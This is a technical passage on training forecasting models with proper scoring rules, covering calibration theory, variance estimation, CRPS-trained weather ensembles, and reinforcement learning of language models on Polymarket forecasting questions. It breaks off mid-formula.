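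A model trained on a proper score reports the true probability of the event given its inputs if four conditions hold. First, the score is strictly proper, so the true probabilities have a lower expected loss than any other forecast. Second, some value of θ reproduces those probabilities. Third, the data are unlimited and come from the conditions in which people will use the model, so the average score in training equals the expected score in use. Fourth, the search finds the θ with the lowest average score.

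The words "given its inputs" limit the conclusion. A rain model whose only input is the day of the week could satisfy every premise and would forecast roughly the base rate every day.

A developer can lose strict propriety by accident. Label smoothing, a common technique in training neural networks, replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with numbers such as 0.95 and 0.05. With those values, the forecast that minimizes expected loss is 0.05 + 0.9q, where q is the true probability, so an event with a true probability of 0.99 gets a forecast of 0.94. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) turns label smoothing off in the default settings of one of its networks because it makes the loss improper. A simple change like this often restores strict propriety, but the guarantee's other premises are harder to repair.

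### Models that cannot represent the truth

A misspecified model cannot match q(x) with any setting of its parameters. With unlimited data and a successful search, training still finds the parameters that give the smallest average divergence from q(x). Under the Brier score, this divergence is the squared distance from q(x). Other proper scores measure divergence differently and may select different parameters.

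The closest version need not be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression on a single input, x. Half of the cases are events, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3, and half are non-events, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The true probability of an event is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

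Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The curve with the lowest expected log score is σ(1.45x), which passes through 0.19 at x = −1 and 0.81 at x = 1. Events this model forecasts at 0.8 happen half the time, and events it forecasts at 0.82 always happen. The model's average log score is 0.424, compared with 0.347 for the true probabilities. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.693, so minimising the score moves the model away from it. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library, nevertheless says logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimises the log score directly.

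The whole gap between 0.424 and 0.347 is calibration error, because the curve gives every x a different forecast and so loses no information. With enough data, isotonic regression would remove this error. Platt scaling would change nothing, because applying a linear function to the log odds gives another logistic regression, and this one is already the best.

Logistic regression still has a weaker guarantee that its average forecast equals the base rate, because at the minimum of the log score, a small change to the intercept cannot lower the score. But this holds only for the population the training data came from. If people use the model only on cases with x between 0 and 1, the event still happens half the time, but the average forecast is 0.67. A model that had learned q(x) itself would still be right on these cases unless the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, and then the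 developer would need outcomes from the new conditions to correct it.

### Calibration and the gain left for a correction

A simple correction to the logistic curve's forecasts would have lowered its loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove that such a correction lowers the loss of miscalibrated models in general. They also prove that it can lower the loss of a nearly calibrated model only slightly.

They consider corrections that change a forecast p to p + η(p), where η(p) lies between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than p does. This rules out sudden jumps. The "post-processing gap" is the largest reduction in the expected Brier score that any such correction can achieve. The "smooth calibration error" is the largest value, over the same functions η, of

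average of (y − f(x)) · η(f(x)).

For a calibrated model this average is zero whatever η is, because the outcomes at each forecast value average out to the forecast. If the model is overconfident at high forecasts, an η that is negative there makes the average positive. The theorem states that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

The proof is short. Expanding the square shows that a correction η lowers the Brier score by

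2 × average of (y − f(x)) · η(f(x)) − average of η(f(x))².

The first average is at most the smooth calibration error and the second is never negative, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let β be the value of the first average for any given η. Applying the correction βη lowers the score by 2β² minus β² times the average of η², which is at least β² because η² is at most 1. If the correction pushes a forecast outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest endpoint lowers the score further.

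The overconfident model from the first section predicted 0.9 on 40% of days, and the event happened on 60% of those days. Its smooth calibration error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and its post-processing gap is 0.036, the improvement from recalibration. The theorem relates the two only loosely, since it places the gap anywhere between 0.014 and 0.24. It is more useful when the gap is tiny. If no smooth correction can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar theorem holds for the log score, with corrections applied to the log odds instead of the probabilities.

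A model can meet this condition and still be far from the truth, as a constant forecast of the base rate does. The theorem therefore guarantees calibration but not resolution, though it needs a weaker premise than that the model can represent q(x).

Whether a model meets the condition depends on whether it can represent a corrected version of its own forecasts. A decision tree can, because the correction only changes the number at the end of each branch. A deep neural network can represent a smooth correction with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised kind of training that minimises the Brier score plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. If a correction adds at most one unit of complexity, the smooth calibration error cannot exceed √λ. They also suggest that ordinary training of a deep network would find any improvement this simple, but they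 call that conjecture informal and speculative.

### Limited data and overconfidence

The theorem is about the expected loss over the whole population, but training lowers the loss on a finite set of cases. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, it can keep lowering its training log score by making all its probabilities more extreme. On new cases some of its answers are wrong, and each confident mistake adds a lot to the log score.

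For example, suppose a network is right on 90% of new cases and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Its log score is 0.325. After more training it is right on 92% of new cases, but it now gives every answer a probability of 0.99, and its log score has worsened to 0.378. The network has still learned something, because it would score 0.279 if it gave every answer a probability of 0.92. The Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes less heavily, improves from 0.090 to 0.079.

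Guo and colleagues observed this in 2017, when they found that the neural networks of the time were often miscalibrated and that the log score began to overfit before accuracy did, as Berta and colleagues recount. Their finding does not hold for neural networks in general. Błasiok and colleagues cite work from 2005 that found much smaller networks well calibrated, and more recent work that found the same for newer image classifiers and for language models. They attribute the difference to the training data. Developers trained the image classifiers of Guo's time to fit small datasets perfectly, so the training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new cases. With massive datasets the two losses are nearly the same, so if the training loss can't easily be reduced further, neither can the loss on new cases. This explanation is plausible, but Błasiok and colleagues did not test it, and Berta and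 colleagues note that calibration still varies considerably with the network's design and training.

A traditional remedy is early stopping. The developer holds out validation data, measures the log score on it after each epoch (one pass through the training data), and uses the version of the network with the lowest score. Berta and colleagues argue that this picks the wrong epoch. Calibration error and resolution usually reach their best values at different times, so the lowest total is a compromise between them. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation log score after temperature scaling, and applying that scaling to the chosen network, because a developer can repair calibration afterwards but not resolution.

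They tested this with two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet. They trained each network ten times on each of three datasets, for 300 epochs each time, and reserved 10% of the training data for validation. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. The table gives the average log score on test data. Every result includes temperature scaling after training, so the two columns differ only in the choice of epoch.

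| Network and dataset | Epoch with the lowest log score | Epoch with the lowest log score after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain is about 3% on CIFAR-100, well outside the margin of error of 0.008 or less, and almost nothing on SVHN. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 did not improve. ResNet-18 classified 73.2% of images correctly with the usual rule and 73.0% with the new one. Choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy was less reliable and gave the worst log score on SVHN.

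Berta and colleagues also compared the rules on 196 tabular datasets. Their rule's advantage became clear only at about 10,000 cases, 1,600 of which were used for validation. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to show which rule was better, and Berta and colleagues warn that their measure can overfit a small validation set.

Berta and colleagues show mathematically that the two optima can separate even in logistic regression, using two normally distributed classes. The direction of the model's weight vector determines its resolution, and the vector's length determines how extreme its probabilities are. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. This penalty affects both direction and length, and the strength that gives the best direction need not give the right length. In one typical setting, choosing the penalty for resolution and rescaling afterwards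 lowers the log score by 2%, and in the most favourable settings by up to 25%. Calibration is best under a stronger penalty than resolution when most inputs are about equally informative, and under a weaker one when a few informative inputs are mixed with many poor ones.

### Fitting a mean and a variance

Many networks forecast a normal distribution, as Rasp and Lerch's did, but learn its mean μ and variance σ² by minimising the log score. Apart from a constant, that score is

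½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each number in proportion to its effect on the loss. For the predicted mean μ, that effect is (μ − y)/σ², so a case with a large predicted variance σ² contributes little to learning the mean.

This makes sense if the outcome really is noisy, but early in training the variance may be large only because the network has not yet learned the pattern. Suppose the predicted standard deviation σ has adjusted to the size of the errors, so that σ is 0.01 for cases with an error of 0.01 and 0.2 for cases with an error of 0.2. The effects on the mean are then 100 and 5, so the cases the network already predicts well have 20 times as much effect as the badly predicted ones. Under plain squared error, the badly predicted cases would have 20 times as much effect.

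In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With squared error, the network learned the curve in 100,000 updates. With the log score, it still fit poorly after ten million. It first settled on roughly the best straight line, with a variance large enough to cover the misses. It then began to fit the curve at one end, where the variance shrank, and those cases dominated the training. The true curve still had the lowest expected log score, but the search failed to find it.

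Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each case's log score by σ^(2β) and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary log score, and setting β = 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error would. They recommend starting with β = 0.5, using the weighted loss only for training, and monitoring progress with the ordinary log score.

In a test of predicting how objects move when a robot arm handles them, β = 0.5 cut the typical error of the mean from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and improved the log score from −18.7 to −24.7. (The log score of a continuous quantity can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) When the network estimated distances in photographs of rooms, the error of the mean fell slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log score worsened from 4.5 to 7.5. Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails, gave the best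 log score on the robot task, −30.4, but a less accurate mean than β-NLL. A developer who uses these remedies may therefore have to decide whether the mean or the whole distribution matters more.

It is less clear how often the gradient problem occurs in practice. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppression of the mean for datasets in which some target values are rare. But Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally did not see it in their experiments. They found that many existing methods did well if training continued until the mean stopped improving and the variance was then readjusted on held-out data. Longer training is not always enough, though, as the sine curve example shows.

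Jordahn and colleagues considered the need for held-out data the more serious problem. A large enough network can reproduce every training outcome exactly. Once the errors are zero, shrinking the variance always improves the training log score, so the variance collapses towards zero and the forecasts for new cases become far too confident.

Even a simple model understates the variance if it learns the mean from the same data. In linear regression with 50 coefficients and 100 cases, the average squared error is half the true noise variance on the training data, but one and a half times that variance on new outcomes at the same inputs. A variance fitted to the training errors is therefore only a third of the average squared error on new outcomes.

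Jordahn and colleagues train the network to predict only the mean, keep it fixed, and then fit a simple variance model to its errors on held-out data. The variance model takes its inputs from the network's intermediate layers, because the last layer may have discarded information that matters for the variance but not for the mean. For the internal energy of small molecules, this method got a better log score than a network that learned mean and variance together (−3.46 compared with −2.93, where lower is better). For polarisability, the joint method did better (−1.36 compared with −1.04).

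Changing only the weights in the loss does not solve this problem. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) reports a test of β-NLL and a related loss on a network that infers the unknown parameters of a statistical model. It compares them with cross-fitting, which fits the variance to errors on cases not used to learn the mean. β-NLL improved the log score by about 0.9, less than a tenth of the improvement from cross-fitting, and the network remained overconfident with either loss.

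## Training ensemble models on the CRPS

A network that outputs a mean and a variance describes its forecast with a formula, which is enough for the temperature at one station. A global forecast covers temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at up to a million places and many heights, and nobody has a usable formula for how they all vary together. An ensemble avoids the need for one by describing the forecast with examples of possible weather. The network takes the current weather and random numbers, called noise, and returns a complete weather map for six hours later. Running it again on that map with fresh noise gives the weather after twelve hours, and so on for 15 days. Repeating the whole process with different noise gives another forecast, or member, and the members together form the ensemble.

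The log score needs the probability density of the outcome, which a set of samples doesn't provide. The CRPS needs only the samples, as its second form shows:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

In each training step, the computer picks a past date, runs the network at least twice with independent noise, and uses the resulting members as draws of X and X′. The outcome y usually comes from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. The computer scores every variable at every place, averages the scores and adjusts the parameters. Once the noise is fixed, a member is a differentiable function of the parameters, so gradient descent works. Developers of earlier generative networks often trained them against a second network, the critic, which isn't needed when training on a scoring rule. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (Pacchiardi,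 Dueben and colleagues, 2021) describes training against a critic as unstable and prone to "mode collapse", in which the network's output shrinks to a single point.

The first term rewards members close to the outcome, and the second rewards spread. Without the second term, the network would score best by putting every member at the median.

The first machine learning weather models used squared error, which does not reward spread among ensemble members. Suppose a storm will bring 20 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal probability, and none to the other. A single forecast that puts the storm over one town is exactly right half the time and 20 mm out at both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 200 per town. Meteorologists call this error at both towns the double penalty. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has a squared error of 100 per town, although that outcome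 never happens. Under the CRPS, an ensemble whose members all forecast 10 mm for both towns has a loss of 10 mm per town, while an ensemble that places the storm over each town in half of its members has a loss of 5 mm per town.

The same effect appears on real maps. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the machine learning model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The version trained on squared error gradually lost small-scale detail between the first and tenth days of the forecast. The ensemble members of the version trained on a form of the CRPS showed no visible blurring.

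### Small ensembles and the fair CRPS

For M members x₁, …, x_M, the plain estimate of the CRPS replaces both expectations with averages:

(1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The double sum includes M comparisons of a member with itself, which are always zero, so on average the estimate subtracts only 1 − 1/M of what it should for spread. With one member it subtracts nothing, and the score is the absolute error |x − y|, so the best report is the median.

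With two members, x₁ below x₂, the plain estimate is

½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ¼(x₂ − x₁).

Let G(x) be the true probability that the outcome is at most x. Raising x₁ slightly changes the expected loss at the rate G(x₁) − ¼, and raising x₂ changes it at the rate G(x₂) − ¾. Both rates are zero when x₁ is the lower quartile and x₂ the upper quartile, so a forecaster who can choose two numbers should report the quartiles.

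A network driven by noise can't place its two members like this, because they are independent draws from the same distribution. Its best distribution under the two-member estimate is the true one with everything outside the quartiles cut off. If tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 18 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the network would never forecast below 16.65 or above 19.35 degrees, although half of all outcomes lie outside that range. Its forecasts would have a standard deviation of 0.76 degrees. In general, the plain estimate with M members cuts off a share 1/(2M) at each end, which is only 1% with 50 members. But every extra member in training requires another run of a very large network, so developers have trained their models with as few as two.

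The fair CRPS corrects the bias by counting only the comparisons between different members:

(1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The expected value of the fair CRPS is the exact CRPS of the distribution the network samples from, however small the ensemble. With two members, the score is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member.

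A network can't get a good fair score just by spreading its members as far apart as possible, because the members are drawn independently. If a network outputs −100 or +100 degrees with equal probability, both members will land on the same side half the time, and each of those pairs scores about 100 degrees. If the members could coordinate, with one always at −100 and the other always at +100, the fair score would be zero every day for a worthless forecast. The correction is valid only for independent members, which matters in testing as well as training. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) train their network on the fair score but test it with the plain one. Their ensemble takes equal numbers of members from four separately trained networks, so its members are not fully independent.

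The fair CRPS also has a loophole. If all members but one equal the outcome, the last one can take any value without changing the score, because its distance from the outcome raises the score by exactly as much as its distance from the other members lowers it. The table shows this for two members and an outcome of 18 degrees.

| Members | Plain CRPS | Fair CRPS | Almost fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
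| 18 and 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 and 19 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 18 and 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 18 and 60 | 10.5 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 20 and 21 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.0125 |

The loophole does not change which distribution has the lowest expected score, because the network is penalized when it draws two wild members at once. But such pairs are rare, so the expected penalty can be small. If the outcome is certain to be 18 degrees, and the network forecasts 18 in 99% of its draws and 58 in the rest, its expected loss is only 0.004 degrees. Exact ties between a member and the outcome are also more common than one might expect, because developers train large networks with numbers rounded to 16 bits or fewer.

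Lang and colleagues therefore trained on an "almost fair" CRPS, a mixture of 95% fair and 5% plain. In the last column of the table, the wild member at 60 degrees now increases the loss, so training will tend to pull it back. For the example network that is wild in 1% of its draws, the expected loss rises from 0.004 to 0.014 degrees. The mixture also brings back a little of the old bias. With two members, the best distribution under the mixture is the true one without its most extreme 1.25% at each end, which reduces the standard deviation of a normal distribution by about 8%.

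None of these estimates corrects errors that come from the network itself. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that when a model cannot represent the true distribution, training on the CRPS tends to produce less spread than maximum likelihood does.

### AIFS-CRPS

Lang and colleagues trained ECMWF's model, which has 229 million parameters, mainly on the reanalysis for 1979 to 2017. They trained one version on a grid with points about 110 km apart, using four ensemble members per training step, and another on a 30 km grid, using two. They first trained the model to forecast six hours ahead and then gradually extended the forecasts to three days, with the loss covering every forecast step.

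They compared 50-member ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble, which has a 9 km grid, on forecasts from February to September 2024. The new model's scores were 5 to 20% better for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere. Above about 16 km they could be worse, probably because the loss gave those levels little weight. The 30 km version forecast rainfall better than the physical ensemble for about the first eight days, but worse towards the end of the 15 days. A 15-day forecast for one member took four minutes on a single graphics processor.

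Outside the tropics, the ensemble was too wide for several variables, although the small bias in the almost fair score would suggest one that is too narrow. Lang and colleagues think the starting conditions are responsible. In training, all members started from the same state, but for the forecasts they took the starting conditions from the physical ensemble, to which ECMWF adds extra perturbations to obtain enough spread. First tests with weaker perturbations gave better results. A network trained with a good loss function can thus still produce a badly calibrated ensemble if its inputs in use differ from those in training.

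In long forecasts, smooth fields such as air pressure developed wiggly contour lines, a problem that had little to do with spread at single places. The network predicts the change from one map to the next, and small errors in that change accumulated. Lang and colleagues removed most of the wiggles by reducing the previous map to a much coarser resolution before adding the predicted change.

### Scoring each place separately

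The training loss of AIFS-CRPS averages scores computed separately for each place, so it ignores how the places vary together. Suppose two valleys drain into the same river, and either both get heavy rain or neither does, with equal probability. With 1 for heavy rain and 0 for none, one ensemble has the members (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both ensembles give each valley a 50% chance of heavy rain, so they get the same score in each valley, whatever happens. But the first ensemble correctly gives a 50% chance that the valleys flood the river together, while the second gives this no chance.

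The average of the separate scores is therefore proper for the joint distribution but not strictly proper, because the wrong ensemble scores as well as the right one. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) makes the same point about global models and adds that networks trained this way tend to reproduce large weather patterns well but have too little variation at small scales.

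Scoring a quantity that depends on both valleys, such as their total rainfall, can expose the wrong ensemble. The actual total is either 2 or 0. The members (1, 1) and (0, 0) have totals of 2 and 0, which gives a plain CRPS of 0.5. The members (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a total of 1, which gives a CRPS of 1. Meteorologists test joint structure in this way with "pooled" scores, which they calculate for the average or maximum over a region.

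Google DeepMind's FGN (functional generative network) does well on such tests although it was trained only on separate scores. Alet and colleagues train it with the fair CRPS and two members per step. They compared it with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model that starts from random noise and refines it into a map in many passes. GenCast is trained to model the joint distribution of the whole map, so one would expect it to have the advantage here. Both models produced 56 members for each forecast in 2023.

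| Measure | FGN's average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| CRPS at single places | 6.5% |
| CRPS of regional averages | 8.7% |
| CRPS of regional maxima | 7.5% |
| CRPS of wind speed, computed from two wind components | 4.8% |

FGN also predicted tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead, and produced a forecast eight times faster. FGN is much larger than GenCast and combines four networks, which explains part of the gain. But a single network with GenCast's number of layers, trained only on one-step forecasts, beat GenCast on almost every measure. One-step training rules out an indirect penalty for poor joint structure. When a network trains on its own earlier forecasts, a map whose parts do not fit together will probably spoil the next map and worsen the later scores.

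Alet and colleagues suspect that the reason is how the noise enters the network. Each map consists of 87 million numbers, but all its randomness comes from just 32 numbers, which act on every part of the map through the same parameters. In the example of the valleys, sharing a single random number would not be enough to ensure the right pairing. The network could make both valleys wet when the number is positive, or one wet when it is positive and the other when it is negative. Each valley's score would be the same either way. But a network that applies the same parameters everywhere will presumably respond to the number in the same way in two neighbouring valleys with similar weather. It would need extra complexity to learn the wrong pairing.

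Using few random numbers may help a model learn joint structure, but other designs can learn it too. According to *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), ECMWF's ensemble model draws independent noise at each of 40,320 points of its internal grid and still produces useful maps. The paper also reports that U-Cast, a 2026 model built on a standard image-processing network, matches GenCast at a coarse resolution after training on the CRPS.

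Alet and colleagues also found faint honeycomb patterns in FGN's maps. The patterns follow the network's internal mesh and appear mostly in high-altitude humidity, to which the loss gives little weight. They suggest that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few and may force neighbouring places to vary together when they should not. One of their trained networks produced unstable forecasts, which they noticed from the amount of variation at different scales, so they replaced it.

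### Scores for the whole map

The energy score extends the CRPS to many quantities at once. X and y become whole maps, and the straight-line distance ‖X − y‖, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all places, replaces the absolute difference:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The energy score is strictly proper for the joint distribution. In the valleys example, the correct ensemble scores 0.35 and the wrong one scores 0.65.

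But the difference almost disappears on large maps. For example, a map might have 100 independent regions, each with 100 places whose temperatures are always equal. Suppose a forecast has the right distribution at every place but treats all 10,000 places as independent. Its expected energy score is only about 0.1% worse than that of the true distribution, because the distance between two maps combines so many contributions that it hardly varies. A forecast with the right joint structure would score equally badly with a bias of one twentieth of a standard deviation at every place. The energy score is still strictly proper, but with limited data, training will mostly correct other errors first. *Scoring rule nets*, by Roordink and Hess, also lists insensitivity to correlation among the energy score's known drawbacks.

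Their alternative, the conditional CRPS, scores one quantity on its own and then scores the next one given the observed value of the first. In the valley example, if it rains in the first valley, the correct forecast gives the second a rain probability of 1 and the wrong forecast gives it 0. The method is more sensitive to errors in correlation, but it needs the conditional distributions. Roordink and Hess obtain these from formulas, so the method is better suited to networks that output such formulas than to networks that output samples.

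The variogram score compares the forecast and observed size of the difference between each pair of places. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding 10 degrees to the forecast everywhere does not change this score, so it is proper but not strictly proper and has to be combined with a score for the values themselves. They also apply scores to small patches of the map, where relationships between neighbours count for more. Patched scores miss relationships over long distances, but a small additional term for the whole map can cover these.

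Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, tested whether such scores improve ECMWF's model. They trained three versions on a 110 km grid, using the almost fair CRPS, the energy score for the whole map, or an energy score for each point's neighbourhood plus a weak term for the whole map. Outside the tropics, the three versions had practically the same forecast skill. In the tropics, training with the neighbourhood score worked best, and training with the whole-map score worked slightly worse than training with the CRPS. The ranking was the same when they evaluated the forecasts with either energy score instead of the CRPS.

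The differences were clearer in the forecast maps. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield trained smaller versions of the model with twelve different losses and measured the forecasts' variation at each spatial scale. The plain CRPS and the energy score for the whole map both controlled small-scale variation poorly. Losses that score different scales separately gave more realistic maps. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the choice among these losses. They caution that larger models trained for longer might need less help of this kind.

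*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) introduced the multi-scale loss that ECMWF's operational ensemble model now uses. The loss splits each map into broad patterns and progressively finer details, by smoothing the map to different degrees and subtracting the results from one another, and then calculates the CRPS for each part. For the two valleys, this amounts to scoring their average rainfall and each valley's departure from that average. The average is 1 or 0 in the correct ensemble and always ½ in the wrong one, so the two ensembles no longer get the same score. Using two scales adds very little to the compute needed for training.

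A related method splits the map into waves of different lengths and scores those. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) adds this kind of score to the CRPS for a regional forecast at 2.5 km resolution. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* reports that adding such a score also makes training stable with a lot of noise and two members. With it, the model needed neither the almost fair mixture nor a small set of random numbers like FGN's.

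### Operational forecasts in 2026

Google still trains its current operational model, WeatherNext 3, on separate scores. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a larger successor to WeatherNext 2, which uses the FGN method. The new model issues a 64-member ensemble every hour. In tests on 2024, its CRPS for the upper atmosphere was about 5% better than its predecessor's, roughly equivalent to forecasting six hours further ahead with the same skill.

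Rasp and colleagues also compared the operational forecasts of WeatherNext 3 and ECMWF's machine learning ensemble from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 had a lower CRPS for all upper-air variables, by about 10% on average in the first week. Six weeks is a short period, and the two models differ in size, data and much else, so the comparison does not show which loss is better. It also scores each place separately. WeatherNext 3 trains on this kind of score, which cannot detect the joint structure that ECMWF's multi-scale loss is meant to improve. Rasp and colleagues call the joint structure of FGN's forecasts largely realistic, but they also discuss artefacts in WeatherNext 3's output.

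The larger network also made it harder to maintain enough spread. The spread learned in training is too small for new data, as is a variance learned from training errors. Rasp and colleagues counter this with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. During training, all members share the same selection, so dropout cannot produce the spread that the CRPS rewards. When the network makes forecasts, each member gets its own selection, which adds to the spread learned in training.

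The method did not solve the problem for the strength and size of tropical cyclones, where the ensemble was narrower than that of WeatherNext 2. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger network overfitted the cyclone data.

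## Training language models to forecast with a score as the reward

A weather network outputs numbers, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the score. A language model writes its forecast as text. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picks each at random from a distribution, and may write several paragraphs about the evidence before it ends with "0.7". A computer can't trace the effect of a small change in that number back through the text to the parameters, so developers use reinforcement learning. They have the model answer the same question several times, score each answer against the outcome, and adjust the parameters to make the better-scoring answers more likely.

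### From a question to an update

Training needs questions whose outcomes the developer knows and the model does not. A developer can use past events, without waiting for new questions to resolve, if those events happened after the model's training data ends. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took their questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. It is difficult to keep later information out of the headlines.

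The model, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy, then produces several rollouts. Each is a complete response with its own reasoning and its own final probability. The reward for a rollout is the negative of a proper score, here −(p − y)². Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, compares the rollouts on the same question. In its simplest form, it gives a rollout with reward rᵢ the advantage

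Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the group.

The update makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose four rollouts report 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and the true probability is 0.7.

| Report | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
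| 0.6 | −0.065 | +0.135 | −0.005 |
| 0.7 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| 0.8 | +0.055 | −0.145 | −0.005 |

On any single question, one of the exaggerated reports scores best. If the event happens, the model learns to write more responses like the one that gave 0.8. The correct report scores best only on average, over many similar questions. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that with G rollouts, the expected value of this advantage is 1 − 1/G times the true one. This factor is the same for every report, so subtracting the group average preserves the proper score's incentives.

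ReMax, the other method that Turtel and colleagues used, subtracts a baseline learned during training instead of the group average. A baseline that doesn't depend on the reported number cannot change which report does best. GRPO also limits, or "clips", how much one batch of rollouts can change the probability of a token. Bereket and Leskovec found no effect of clipping on calibration, even with very tight limits.

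### A 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions

Turtel and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it answers. They trained it on 10,000 questions in chronological order, using each question only once because repetition led to severe overfitting. In training, a rollout without a readable probability received a reward of −1, the same as the worst possible forecast. In testing, they scored such a failure as 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5. Using this milder rule in training would have been risky, because a model that could not predict the answer better than chance could have stopped giving forecasts without lowering its average reward.

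The original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When trained with this version, the model drifted towards extreme forecasts. It gave 39.3% of the questions a probability below 10% or above 90%, and many forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. For example, when asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model described the probability as "almost zero" in its reasoning and answered 0.000.

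Without the division, only 7.9% of the forecasts were that extreme, but some of the reasoning became garbled. An answer about the quarterback Patrick Mahomes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, and others broke off halfway through words. Turtel and colleagues then added penalties for foreign-language passages, random strings and missing explanations, and expanded the training set with 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. Both problems became milder, though some garbled sentences remained.

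They tested the results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The table also gives the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap, over ten bins of forecasts, between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
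| GRPO without the division, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The best trained model beat o1, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI, by 0.011 or 0.012 in Brier score, depending on rounding. But its score combines seven runs, and combining runs usually improves the score even without training. The ReMax model trained on 10,000 questions scored 0.199, with a confidence interval that includes o1's score, and the GRPO model's lead over o1 was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that training brought a small model level with o1 in accuracy and made it better calibrated.

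The market was far ahead of both, but the model's disagreements with it seem to have contained some information. In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues bought one share per question on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, adding a cent to each price for costs. The combined ReMax model made $52 over the whole test set, and o1 made $39. The profit on such a bet depends on whether the forecast is above or below the price, not on how far, so a forecaster can make money from a market that has a much better Brier score.

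### Why dividing by the standard deviation breaks propriety

GRPO's first successes were in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. There the division puts easy and hard questions on a common scale. In forecasting it changes which report does best. Bereket and Leskovec analysed this for yes-or-no events, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to any number of outcomes. In a large group of rollouts, the update behaves as if the probability of each outcome k were proportional to

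q(k)/σ(k),

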